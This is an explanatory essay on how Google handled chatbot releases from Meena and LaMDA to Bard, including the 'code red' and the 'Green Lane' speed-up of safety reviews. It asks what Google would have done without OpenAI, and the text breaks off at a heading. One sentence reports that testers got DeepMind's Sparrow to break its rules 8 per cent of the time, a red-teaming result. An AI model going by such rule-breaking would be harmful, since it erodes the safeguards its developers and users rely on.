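# Google's response to ChatGPT and what it shows about how Google would have acted without OpenAI

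## Why Google's conduct is used as a yardstick, and the problem with it

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. Google had worked on the same technology for years but had no comparable product open to the public. Within weeks the press reported a "code red", or state of alarm, inside Google. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public within four months of ChatGPT's release. By the end of 2023 it had also merged its two AI laboratories and begun to release a new family of models called Gemini.

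Chatbots of this kind run on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next fragment of a passage. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its answers, teaches it to follow instructions. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time. Google's researchers developed the transformer, the design that every modern language model uses, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*.

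### The claim that needs a comparison

People ask how Google would have acted without OpenAI largely because of how safety-focused AI companies justify their own existence. Anthropic, for example, thinks AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, yet develops it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes this as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. OpenAI began with a similar idea. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

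The argument depends on the prediction that firms without a safety mission would have built much the same systems at much the same time, but with less care. That prediction could be wrong about timing or care. A lab that started a race brought the danger forward if Google alone would have moved years later, and the lab's own care added little if Google would have been just as careful. Anthropic has acknowledged the first risk. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for safety research on large models, because some dangers may appear only in them and some safety methods work only on them, but it also warns against research that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology. The company trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. It began to deploy Claude after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, about three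 months after ChatGPT's release.

Testing the prediction therefore requires estimating what ordinary profit-driven firms would have done on their own. Google is the obvious firm to look at because it had the researchers, the money, and a business to protect.

### The companies

Google is the main subsidiary of Alphabet, a holding company, and Sundar Pichai runs both. Until 2023 Google had two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain, in the United States, produced the transformer. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for roughly $500 million, according to Goldman. DeepMind became famous for programs that mastered the game of Go and predicted the shapes of proteins.

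Musk, Altman and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, according to DW (2026). The founders' motives are now being litigated. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) cites pre-trial evidence that Musk and Altman agreed to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies behind Google and Facebook; OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's real concern was beating Google. In both accounts, OpenAI's founders measured themselves against Google.

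Microsoft is OpenAI's partner and, through Bing, Google's competitor in search. In September 2016, years before ChatGPT, Altman sent Musk draft terms under which OpenAI would get $60 million worth of computing from Microsoft for $10 million. The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* reports that Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* says that Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021.

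### Why a chatbot worried a search company

Google's search engine returns a page of links, and Google sells advertisers space on that page, usually charging them for each click. ChatGPT could instead supply the information in plain sentences, as Grant and Metz wrote in their December 2022 report on the code red. A person who has the answer has less reason to look at the links or click on an advertisement.

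Much of Alphabet's revenue depended on those clicks. In the last quarter of 2022, Alphabet reported that "Google Search & other" brought in $42.6 billion of its $76.0 billion in revenue, or 56 per cent, and that advertising of all kinds brought in $59.0 billion. Google Services, the division that includes search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $21.1 billion, while the cloud business and Alphabet's experimental ventures both lost money. Search revenue was 1.6 per cent lower than a year earlier, but ChatGPT can hardly account for the fall, because it had been public for only the last month of the quarter.

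The same figures make Google's earlier restraint harder to interpret. A chatbot from Google would have competed with its own advertising, so the company had a commercial reason to hold one back, in addition to any caution. An outsider who sees only the delay cannot tell these motives apart, which makes it hard to infer how Google would have behaved later. Caution might have lasted, but the commercial reason would have disappeared once somebody found a way to sell advertisements inside the answers, or once a competitor made waiting more expensive than launching.

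### Why the observed Google is a poor guide

Suppose a baker sells loaves for $5 in a village with no other bakery. A second bakery opens and charges $4, and the first baker cuts his price to $4.10. The newcomer saves the villagers a dollar a loaf, since without it the first baker would still be charging $5. A visitor who arrives a year later and compares the two shops might put the saving at only ten cents.

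The $5 price is the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. The visitor used the first baker as a *comparator*, which in the case of AI means a firm whose conduct is used to estimate what would have happened without the lab being judged. The price cut was *reactive conduct*, meaning something a firm would not have done, or not then or in that form, if a rival had not acted. It made the baker a *contaminated comparator*, because the newcomer had already changed the baker's behaviour, which therefore no longer showed what the village would be like without the newcomer. The baker cut the price according to a *reaction function*, the rule that links what a firm does to how much pressure its rivals put on it. The baker's rule might be to charge ten cents more than the cheapest rival, and $5 when there is none. A visitor who learned that rule could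 work out the $5 price without having seen it.

Google after November 2022 is in the first baker's position. The visitor could only underestimate the newcomer's usefulness, but someone who compares a safety-focused lab with Google could err in either direction. If competition made Google hastier, Google is now less careful than it would have been alone, and the lab looks better by comparison than it should. If Google took up safety practices because rival labs had them, the comparison gives those labs too little credit. Both may have happened, in different parts of the company's work.

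The size of the problem also depends on which lab is being judged. Someone assessing OpenAI has to remove OpenAI's influence from Google's record, but someone assessing Anthropic alone has to remove at most part of it, because OpenAI would have existed whether or not Amodei and his colleagues left. Google's conduct while racing OpenAI may therefore be a fair comparison for Anthropic, except where Google was reacting to Anthropic itself. The full problem remains for anyone assessing whether safety-focused labs as a group have done good.

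It is also unclear which counterfactual to use. If OpenAI had existed but not released ChatGPT, it would still have had its staff, its arrangement with Microsoft, and GPT-4, the stronger model it released in March 2023. Without OpenAI, Anthropic would not have existed either, at least in the form it took. Even then, Google would have had competition. Facebook had its own AI laboratory, and Altman was surely not the only person in 2015 who wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, so another challenger might have appeared, later or with less money.

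OpenAI may have influenced some of what Google did even before ChatGPT. On 11 December 2015, the day of OpenAI's public launch, Altman emailed Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits to kill the project, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. This is a rival's second-hand account, written while the two labs were competing for staff. But if it is even roughly right, part of Google was reacting to OpenAI seven years before the code red. Google's conduct up to 2022 still looks like the better evidence of how it would have acted without OpenAI, because a small research nonprofit competing for staff put far less pressure on Google than a popular product competing for its users.

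### Timing and kind

A rival can cause a *change of timing*, where a firm does sooner what it would have done anyway, or a *change in kind*, where the firm does something it otherwise would not have done, or does it differently. If OpenAI only hurried Google along, Google's later products are still a reasonable guide to what it would have made without OpenAI, only at a later date. But if OpenAI changed what Google was willing to release, or how much checking it did beforehand, adjusting the dates isn't enough to show what Google would have done.

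Pichai has described the launch of Google's chatbot as a matter of timing, saying in a 2025 interview that Goldman quotes that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". A chief executive looking back has reasons to make the gap sound small, and nobody can check his estimate because that later launch never happened. His explanation also suggests that more than timing changed. He said the chatbot still had many problems and was not yet at a level people would have accepted from Google. The extra months would have gone into fixing it, so the later launch he had in mind would have been of a better product. When the lost time would have gone into launch review, meaning the checks for errors, bias, legal risk and harm before release, the change is partly in what gets released as well as when.

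Hassabis has hinted at a larger difference. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), he said he would rather AI had "stayed more of a scientific level" but that it had become too popular for that. His remark is better evidence of what the head of one laboratory wanted than of what Google would have done, because DeepMind belonged to a company that depended on advertising and Hassabis did not yet direct all of the company's AI work when ChatGPT came out.

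Outside commentary often relies only on the order of events. *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, a news article that the AI Now Institute reposted, says that ChatGPT's release "probably pushed others to deployment" and points to Bard's arrival in March 2023. That is plausible, but the sequence alone fits equally well whether ChatGPT sped up Google's launch by a few months or led Google to make a launch it would otherwise have refused.

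### Four questions for each episode

Separating the two effects means going through Google's decisions one at a time and asking the following:

1. What was already under way at Google? A working prototype or a budget that predates the rival's move counts towards a change of timing. A project that managers had considered and turned down counts towards a change in kind.
2. What exactly did the rival do, and when? A product launch, a partnership with Microsoft and a job offer are different events, and Google cannot have reacted to any of them before it knew of them.
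3. By what route did the rival's action reach Google's decision? It might have worked through fear for search revenue, through investors, through the loss of staff, or simply by showing that the public would put up with a chatbot that makes mistakes.
4. What would probably have happened otherwise? The answer should come with a rough date and a degree of confidence, and it should allow for other rivals who might have done the same thing.

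The third question usually has the least evidence, because it concerns conversations inside the company, and the fourth depends heavily on it. If Google moved because ChatGPT had shown that people would tolerate errors, a popular chatbot from any firm could have had the same effect a little later. If it moved because Microsoft was about to put OpenAI's technology into Bing, the effect came from that partnership, and Google might have waited considerably longer without OpenAI.

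### Timeline

- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- December 2015: Musk, Altman and others launch OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- June 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer.
- 2021: Former OpenAI researchers found Anthropic; Google demonstrates its chatbot model LaMDA without releasing it.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and in December the press reports a code red at Google.
- 6 February 2023: Google announces Bard, which it opens to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.
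- April 2023: Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis.
- 6 December 2023: Google announces the first Gemini models.
- November and December 2025: Google releases Gemini 3, and Altman declares a code red at OpenAI.
- 30 September 2026: Google releases Gemini 4 Argon.

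## Google's unreleased chatbots, 2020 to November 2022

Google had a working chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. It kept that chatbot and its successors from the general public until March 2023. Possible reasons include caution, the wish to protect advertising, and a slow internal approval process.

### Meena and LaMDA

On 28 January 2020 Google Brain announced Meena, a chatbot meant to talk about any subject. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and was trained on public social media conversations. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, describe how the team graded it. Raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to someone who loves tennis, but it fails the second test because it would suit almost any remark.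 The score was the average of the two pass rates. Meena scored 79 per cent and people scored 86, with the other chatbots far behind.

Raters had to count a factually wrong reply as not making sense, but neither of the marks they gave measured harm. Meena's replies also did not always make sense. In one sample conversation from *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the research paper on Meena, someone tells a friend that he always picks the same karaoke song and doesn't have the voice for it. Meena, answering for the friend, replied, "That's not how you spell 'Every Breath You Take.'" Adiwardana and Luong left closer study of factual accuracy for later work. They cited safety and bias as the reason for not offering even a research demonstration outside Google, though they said the company might share the trained model in the coming months.

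Google's researchers then trained a larger successor to Meena and renamed it LaMDA. At its developer conference in May 2021, Google showed LaMDA holding conversations in the character of Pluto and of a paper aeroplane. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, according to *LaMDA* (2022), which its developers published that January. They reported that making the model bigger improved its conversation but did less for safety and factual accuracy. Two remedies looked promising: filtering LaMDA's candidate replies for safety with a classifier trained on a small set of human judgements, and letting LaMDA consult outside tools such as a search system and a calculator.

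### The researchers who wanted a release

Daniel De Freitas began building a chatbot at Google as a side project. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight inventors of the transformer, joined him after a demonstration in 2019 or 2020, and they moved the system onto far larger models. According to Shazeer in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), the chatbot became a sensation inside the company.

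In March 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Shazeer and De Freitas had told colleagues the technology could change how people searched the web and used computers, and had asked Google to demonstrate the chatbot publicly and build it into Google Assistant, its voice assistant (summarised in Mogg, *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims*). Executives refused, saying it fell short of the company's standards for the safety and fairness of AI systems. The Journal reported that executives had earlier turned down a limited public release of Meena on the same grounds. Shazeer left in October 2021, according to MediaPost's *Character.AI Co-Founders Return To Google In Licensing Deal*, and he and De Freitas founded Character.AI, whose users chat with invented or imitated personalities.

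Shazeer's own explanation is that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He had an interest in making Google sound timid, and the executives in sounding principled, but in both accounts the chatbot's bad output was the main reason Google refused to release it. The accounts differ on whether Google was worried about the public or its own reputation. Shazeer had another reason to leave. He had concluded that progress depended mostly on scale, and he wanted an application valuable enough to justify spending a billion dollars on a model instead of a million. He chose companionship and entertainment, where he regarded made-up answers as a feature.

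Two former Google researchers had a rival chatbot in public testing by September 2022, about ten weeks before ChatGPT, and Google did not visibly change its plans. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google spent more than $2 billion in 2024 to rehire one of them, Shazeer, and part of his team. Shazeer left again, for OpenAI, in June 2026. Google was already in a race when it rehired him, so the price is weak evidence of what his work would have been worth to it in a less competitive market.

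### Who could use the models in 2022

Google announced PaLM in April 2022. It had 540 billion parameters, about four times as many as LaMDA, and Pichai later credited it with better reasoning, coding and mathematics. Google published the results but did not release the model.

LaMDA 2 followed in May, along with an app called AI Test Kitchen, which gave outsiders their first regular way to try LaMDA. The app offered three demonstrations rather than an open chat window. Users could describe an imaginary place, break a goal into a list of steps, or hold a conversation that LaMDA kept steering back to dogs. Google opened the app first to employees and planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers. In August, Google began letting people in the United States sign up for early access.

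A handful of novelists could try LaMDA more freely through a writing tool called Wordcraft. In *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, O'Brien (2023) reports that some of them found it useful for research, such as listing rabbit breeds and their magical qualities, but found its writing dull and prone to cliché and some gender bias. One of the novelists, Robin Sloan, didn't find it very useful and believed that Google's caution was sincere.

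In September 2022 DeepMind published research on its own chatbot, Sparrow, which looked up evidence on the web to support its answers. Its developers trained it to follow a list of rules, including one against pretending to be human. When testers tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8 per cent of the time. Hassabis told Time magazine in January 2023 that DeepMind was considering a "private beta", a trial for invited users, some time that year. He said it first wanted to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. ChatGPT had been out for six weeks by then, which gave him good reason to hurry, so DeepMind would probably have moved no faster without it.

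### Why Google held back

*Concern about false or harmful output.* The most useful evidence is what Google's people said before they had a rival's success to explain away. O'Brien reports an interview that Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, gave the Associated Press four weeks before ChatGPT came out. Asked whether Google should let people produce text and images in bulk without controls, Ghahramani said "not at this stage", because it would not be responsible for Google to be the one driving that. Google had given a similar reason when it announced Meena almost three years earlier. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, also testified in October 2023 that Google had judged the technology not yet responsible to release because of its factual errors and toxic output.

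Public and internal controversies contributed to Google's caution about releasing AI products. In 2018 Pichai unveiled Duplex, an AI service that telephoned restaurants to book tables and said "um" and "uh" like a person. Commentators accused Google of designing it to deceive the people it called. Nieva, Konrad and Cai, writing in Forbes in February 2023, cite two former Google managers who considered the episode one of many reasons the company became slow to release AI products. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him in July. The Journal reported that executives had considered releasing LaMDA to the public but decided against it because of the controversy inside the company. Google still opened sign-ups for AI Test Kitchen a month after dismissing Lemoine.

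At a staff meeting in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had long had LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur, citing CNBC. Pichai and Dean both argued that mistakes would do more harm to Google than to a young company with little to lose, according to Gizmodo. The reason was that billions of people use Google's search and need to trust its results, as BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* explains. Dean also said that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products".

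These answers are weaker evidence of principle than they may seem. A company can worry about its reputation without caring much about who gets hurt, and Google's treatment of its own critics suggests this may have been true of Google. In the winter of 2020–21 it pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its Ethical AI team, after they co-wrote a paper on biases in the kind of language technology Google used in search. Even Ghahramani's objection was specifically to Google releasing such tools. He was proud that the company published research for others to build on, though some of them were bound to be less careful.

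*Protection of search revenue.* Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, report the Justice Department's theory that Google was well ahead in generative AI and held it back for fear of losing its search monopoly. The department argued this in its antitrust case over Google's dominance of search, which ended in a ruling that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly. The department needed to show harm to consumers, and deliberate delay of a better technology would have been one such harm. Its witnesses and documents mainly showed that Google had long had the talent and the technical means. It pointed to how quickly Google launched once Microsoft had moved as evidence of motive. That speed shows that Google could have launched earlier, but it doesn't establish why Google waited, because a company that had just lowered its safety standards would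 have sped up in the same way.

The Journal's sources also said that executives feared for the search advertising business and Google's reputation, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. The executives worried that a chatbot which condensed websites into a paragraph would take visitors away from publishers and worsen old disputes with them. Running a chatbot also cost much more per question than an ordinary search, which made it unattractive even if it didn't reduce clicks. Pichai rejected the idea that the search business was holding back AI. On an earnings call in early 2023, he described AI as a chance to rethink search.

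*Slow internal approval.* Aidan Gomez, another inventor of the transformer, told Forbes that the structure of a company as large as Google does not allow free product innovation. He left to found the AI company Cohere, and by February 2023 seven of the eight inventors had left Google. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told a Stanford audience that Google did not take the transformer seriously enough after 2017, underinvested in the computing needed to exploit it, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Brin 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*). His remarks support two of the explanations, but he was speaking with hindsight, after Google had caught up.

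The hosts of Hard Fork asked Sundar Pichai how much of Google's delay in releasing a chatbot was about safety and how much was about the product, and he said it was "tough to say" (*Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, 2023).

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Products that could not have hurt search offer a test of the revenue explanation. In May 2022, Google announced one such product, Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Few people who wanted such a picture would otherwise have clicked on an advertisement, so Google had little revenue to protect. It still withheld Imagen, citing misuse and biases in the training data. It also refused to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, which earned little from advertising. Anthropic had no advertising and still kept its first Claude for research through most of 2022, though partly for a different reason,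 its fear of starting a race.

If the approval process had held the chatbots back, De Freitas and Shazeer's proposals would have waited for months without an answer. Instead, executives considered their requests and made a decision about the product, which was not to release it. Bureaucracy and inattention better explain why Google spent too little on scale than why it didn't release its finished chatbots.

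Google relaxed its safety standards in December 2022. The Week's *AI* cites a Bloomberg report that Google's leaders "changed its appetite for risk" that month and that the head of the responsible-innovation group overruled her own team's warning that Bard could cause harm. If Google had held its chatbots back only to protect its revenue, they would already have met its standards and it could have launched them without this change. The reviewers evidently had real objections, which had carried weight until then.

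An internal forecast of lost clicks attached to one of the refusals would strongly support the Justice Department's theory, and a list of specific failures that the researchers had to fix before asking again would count against it. The public evidence suggests that executives refused mainly because they feared that a chatbot that said false or offensive things would harm a company people rely on for correct answers. Refusing also protected search, so executives gave up little, which may have made the decision easier. The fear of harming the company would have weakened once any firm released a popular chatbot and the public forgave its mistakes.

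### How much OpenAI had already changed

The years before ChatGPT are a good baseline only if OpenAI was not already influencing Google. OpenAI's founders had set it up in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, and DeepMind had reportedly tried to outbid it for its first recruits. By 2020 Google's researchers were comparing their work with OpenAI's. Adiwardana and Luong pointed out that Meena had 1.7 times the capacity of OpenAI's GPT-2 and had trained on 8.5 times as much data. They also thanked Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a former Google researcher, for comments on a draft, so researchers at the two labs still treated each other partly as colleagues.

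Pichai told Hard Fork that Google had followed GPT-2 and GPT-3 and knew how good OpenAI's people were. He was surprised by how warmly the public took to ChatGPT, because people at Google had looked more at where such models go wrong. Yet when an interviewer asked him in September 2022 to name Google's competitors, he listed Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and TikTok. Google's researchers seem to have been paying attention to OpenAI well before it figured in the company's strategy.

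OpenAI may still have changed what Google's researchers built. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, compared with Meena's 2.6 billion, and its success showed publicly that larger models worked better. LaMDA and PaLM came afterwards. Shazeer was arguing for scale inside Google at about the same time, so the company might have built larger models anyway, but Brin's account that it would not pay for the computing suggests that it would have built them later. Google also influenced OpenAI's funding. In 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote to his superiors that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training AI models, and that worry drove Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Concern Over Google's Lead Drove OpenAI Investment*. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would still have been worried about Google's lead and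 would have had the same money to invest.

Image generators allow a closer comparison because the two companies announced similar models within weeks of each other. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022, and Google announced Imagen 47 days later, on 23 May. That is too little time to develop such a model from scratch, so Google must already have been working on it. DALL-E 2 may have hurried Google's announcement and certainly shaped it, since Google's researchers reported that human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's. OpenAI began admitting a million people from its waiting list in July and dropped the list in September, but Google waited until November to add a restricted version of Imagen to AI Test Kitchen. Ghahramani admitted that month that the excitement over DALL-E was "a little bit annoying", given how much of the underlying technology Google had developed.

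Language models followed the same pattern. OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google had no comparable service until March 2023. For more than two years, Google saw OpenAI release products it could have matched and barely changed its own release policy. In terms of the reaction function, the pressure was still too low for Google to respond.

The period is therefore fairly good evidence of what Google was willing to release, but much weaker evidence of how fast it would have built large models without OpenAI to keep up with. Google was also slowly opening up. It opened AI Test Kitchen to public sign-ups about three months after giving employees access, and DeepMind was considering a small trial of Sparrow in 2023. At that pace, Google would probably have offered the general public a narrow LaMDA product in 2023 or 2024 and an open-ended chatbot some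 time later. This timeline is a guess from a short record, but it is slower than the few months Pichai later suggested.

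## The code red and the launch of Bard

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, 111 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At Google's earlier pace, a chatbot that anyone could ask about anything was probably more than a year away. Most of the evidence about the weeks between the two releases comes from anonymous employees and from internal documents that reporters saw. Google disputes some of it, but its denials are narrower than they first appear.

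### The alarm

Carpenter (2022) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution* that ChatGPT had gained more than a million users within six days of its release, and asked whether Google should be worried. Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives, met less than two weeks after the release to discuss the company's AI projects. Its members included Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, and Jeff Dean, who told staff at about the same time that Google had to act more conservatively than a startup.

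The public learned of the alarm on 21 December, when Grant and Metz (2022) reported in *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red", which they likened to pulling the fire alarm. One executive described the company's efforts as make or break for its future. According to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, The New York Times had obtained internal memos and audio from a meeting. Pichai had "upended" the work of several groups to respond to the threat. Google had moved teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments onto new AI prototypes and products until a conference in May, and had told some employees to build image generators comparable to DALL-E.

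Trust and safety staff normally look for harm in what other teams build. It is unclear whether Google moved these staff to check the new products more thoroughly or to release the products sooner.

The executives at the meeting still sounded cautious. They talked about limiting prototypes to 500,000 users and warning them that the technology might produce false or offensive statements. They also planned to offer LaMDA to other companies as a cloud service, and perhaps to use it for simple customer support. But one of them pointed out that smaller organisations had "fewer concerns" about releasing such tools, so Google could no longer keep the technology from the public by holding back. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google's plans still resembled the restricted trials it was already running, but on a faster schedule.

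### Founders, products and faster reviews

*Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Grant, 2023) reported on 20 January that Google's founders had held several meetings with executives in December. Page and Brin had given up their daily roles in 2019 and had since visited the offices mostly to look in on experimental ventures. Pichai invited them back, and they reviewed the company's AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to add more chatbot features to the search engine.

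Their interest was much older than ChatGPT. Vic Gundotra, a former senior vice president, recalled that when he showed Page a new Gmail feature around 2008, Page asked why it couldn't write the email itself. Brin now worked with the engineers as well as attending meetings. Pichai said in March 2023 that Brin had been doing so for a while, and he later described him as "sweating out the details of the model" with them, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai recalls Google’s ‘code red’ moment as ChatGPT shook the company*. The founders together control a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes, so they could have pushed for a public chatbot at any time. There is no report that they did so before a rival's chatbot succeeded.

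The January story drew on a slide presentation and two people who knew the plans. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. The New York Times named about ten of the products, including an image editor, a wallpaper maker for Google's Pixel phones, coding tools and a third version of AI Test Kitchen. The review council reviewed plans for some of these less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out. That was too soon for Google to have thought of them in response, so ChatGPT changed their timing at most.

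The products the Times named did not include a general chatbot open to everyone. The closest was AI Test Kitchen, which had so far let people try LaMDA only within narrow limits. The Times did not name every product, so the others may have included a chatbot. But if Google had been about to release one when ChatGPT appeared, that chatbot would have been the obvious product to put at the top of such a presentation.

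The same slides described an initiative called "Green Lane", under which Google pushed the groups that check whether its technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. Google would also find ways for development teams to conduct their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. It set the highest standard for the search demonstration, where its priorities were getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other products, it would try to curb rather than prevent hate, toxicity, danger and misinformation, for example by blocking certain words.

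Google was speeding up these reviews while its filters lagged behind OpenAI's. In an analysis Google compiled, OpenAI's tools were better than Google's in every category at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content. OpenAI's figures were self-reported, so the true gap may have been smaller. The presentation listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the primary risks of the technology. All three could lead to lawsuits against Google, which fits the earlier refusals, when executives seem to have worried at least as much about harm to the company as about harm to users.

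### What Pichai denied

Pichai responded to these reports in the Hard Fork interview, published on 31 March 2023, ten days after Bard opened. When asked what a code red was, he laughed and said, "I did not issue a code red." He added that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one, and that he wasn't quibbling with that. Fortune (2023) noted in April that he denied using the phrase himself but did not deny that a code red happened.

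The two Times stories differ on who declared the code red. In December the paper attributed it to Google's management, which is compatible with Pichai's denial, but in January it wrote that Pichai himself had declared it, which contradicts him. He disputed little else. He confirmed that he was asking teams to move with urgency and that he had called Page and Brin and held a few meetings with them.

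Casey Newton, one of the hosts, had heard that many employees' promotions and bonuses now depended on meeting some goal related to AI. If that is right, it probably changed people's behaviour more than any phrase in an email, because it gave managers far from the chatbot team a personal reason to launch something.

On Green Lane, Pichai said that bottlenecks form when many parts of a large company move at once, and that Google was removing them. He said the work on privacy, safety and responsible AI was, if anything, more important than before. His distinction between delays and safety work is reasonable. A review can take a month because the document sits unopened for three weeks, and cutting that wait makes nobody less safe. But the slides had also mentioned accepting a different level of risk, and his answer did not cover that.

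The phrase has stayed in use since his denial. In a December 2025 article about Altman declaring a code red at OpenAI, Goldman wrote that Google had sounded one over ChatGPT.

### The hundred-day project

In March 2025, Wired reported that Google had given the Bard team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT and had drafted about 100 people from elsewhere in the company to do it. The report was based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Bard opened 100 days after 11 December, a date within the two weeks when the review council met. If the team kept to its deadline, Google had decided to build Bard before the public had heard of any code red.

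Google could develop Bard in a hundred days because it already had LaMDA, a large language model it had first shown in public almost two years earlier. Bard ran on a lighter version of LaMDA. Google had not yet turned the model into a product, however. Pichai told Hard Fork that OpenAI deserved credit for finding a form of the technology that people wanted, and that nobody should underestimate the engineering this takes. Google could have started building a product by 2021, when Shazeer and De Freitas were still at the company and asking for a public demonstration.

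Pichai compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars. He said Google chose a small model out of caution, because it wanted to be sure it could handle a more capable one before releasing it. But in the same interview he said Google would soon move Bard to its stronger PaLM models, perhaps by the time the episode was out. A small model is also cheaper to run for many people, and it isn't clearly safer. It may be less useful to someone who wants to do harm, but it tends to get more things wrong, and wrong answers were Bard's main problem.

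Google had about 80,000 employees test Bard before its release, according to Wired, or roughly two-fifths of Alphabet's workforce at the time. Testing on that scale finds many faults, but how much it protects the public depends on whether anyone can delay the launch because of them.

### The announcement and the telescope

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, when only trusted testers could use it. The next day Microsoft presented a new version of Bing that ran on OpenAI's technology, a plan the press had been reporting since January. The most likely reason for Google's date is that it wanted to announce before Microsoft did, since it gained little else by announcing a chatbot six weeks before the public could try it.

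Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Pichai replied on Hard Fork that Nadella had probably phrased it that way so that interviewers would ask about it, and that Microsoft was an odd company to call anyone else a gorilla. Interviewers kept asking about the remark, and Decoder titled its May interview *Google’s Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023).

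Nadella was only partly right. Google reassigned staff, called in its founders and sped up its reviews in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, well before the Bing event. Microsoft therefore probably influenced when Google announced Bard, but is much less likely to be the reason Google built it. Microsoft's effect on Google is also hard to separate from OpenAI's, because the new Bing used OpenAI's technology, and without it Microsoft would have had nothing comparable to announce that week.

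Google illustrated its announcement with a sample conversation in which someone asked what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard replied that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had taken such a picture with a telescope in Chile in 2004, 17 years before the Webb telescope was launched. Language models are known to make this kind of mistake, because they produce plausible text whether or not it is true. It is more telling that people at Google chose this example to advertise the product and nobody checked it.

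Reporters and astronomers noticed the error within two days, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Reports put the fall in the share price at about 7 to 9 per cent, depending partly on whether they used the day's low or the closing price. Fortune (2023) attributed the whole loss to the error, but two other events probably contributed. Investors had just seen Microsoft's event, and many found Google's presentation in Paris that day thin. The loss was on paper, and Alphabet later recovered it many times over. Still, it was an example of what Google's executives had long argued, that a chatbot's errors would do more damage to Google than to a startup.

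Google opened Bard six weeks later rather than returning to its earlier caution. By then it faced the risk of seeming to have no good chatbot as well as the risk of releasing a flawed one, and the fall in its share price may have reflected both.

When employees raised questions about Bard at a company meeting at the start of March, the head of the product told them it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). This description was convenient because a tool for sparking ideas does not have to be as accurate as people expect a search engine to be, and a tool that is not search does not threaten the advertising around search results. People still asked Bard for facts, and Pichai later said that Google's attempt to steer users towards creative requests had perhaps got a little lost.

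### The ethics review and the opening

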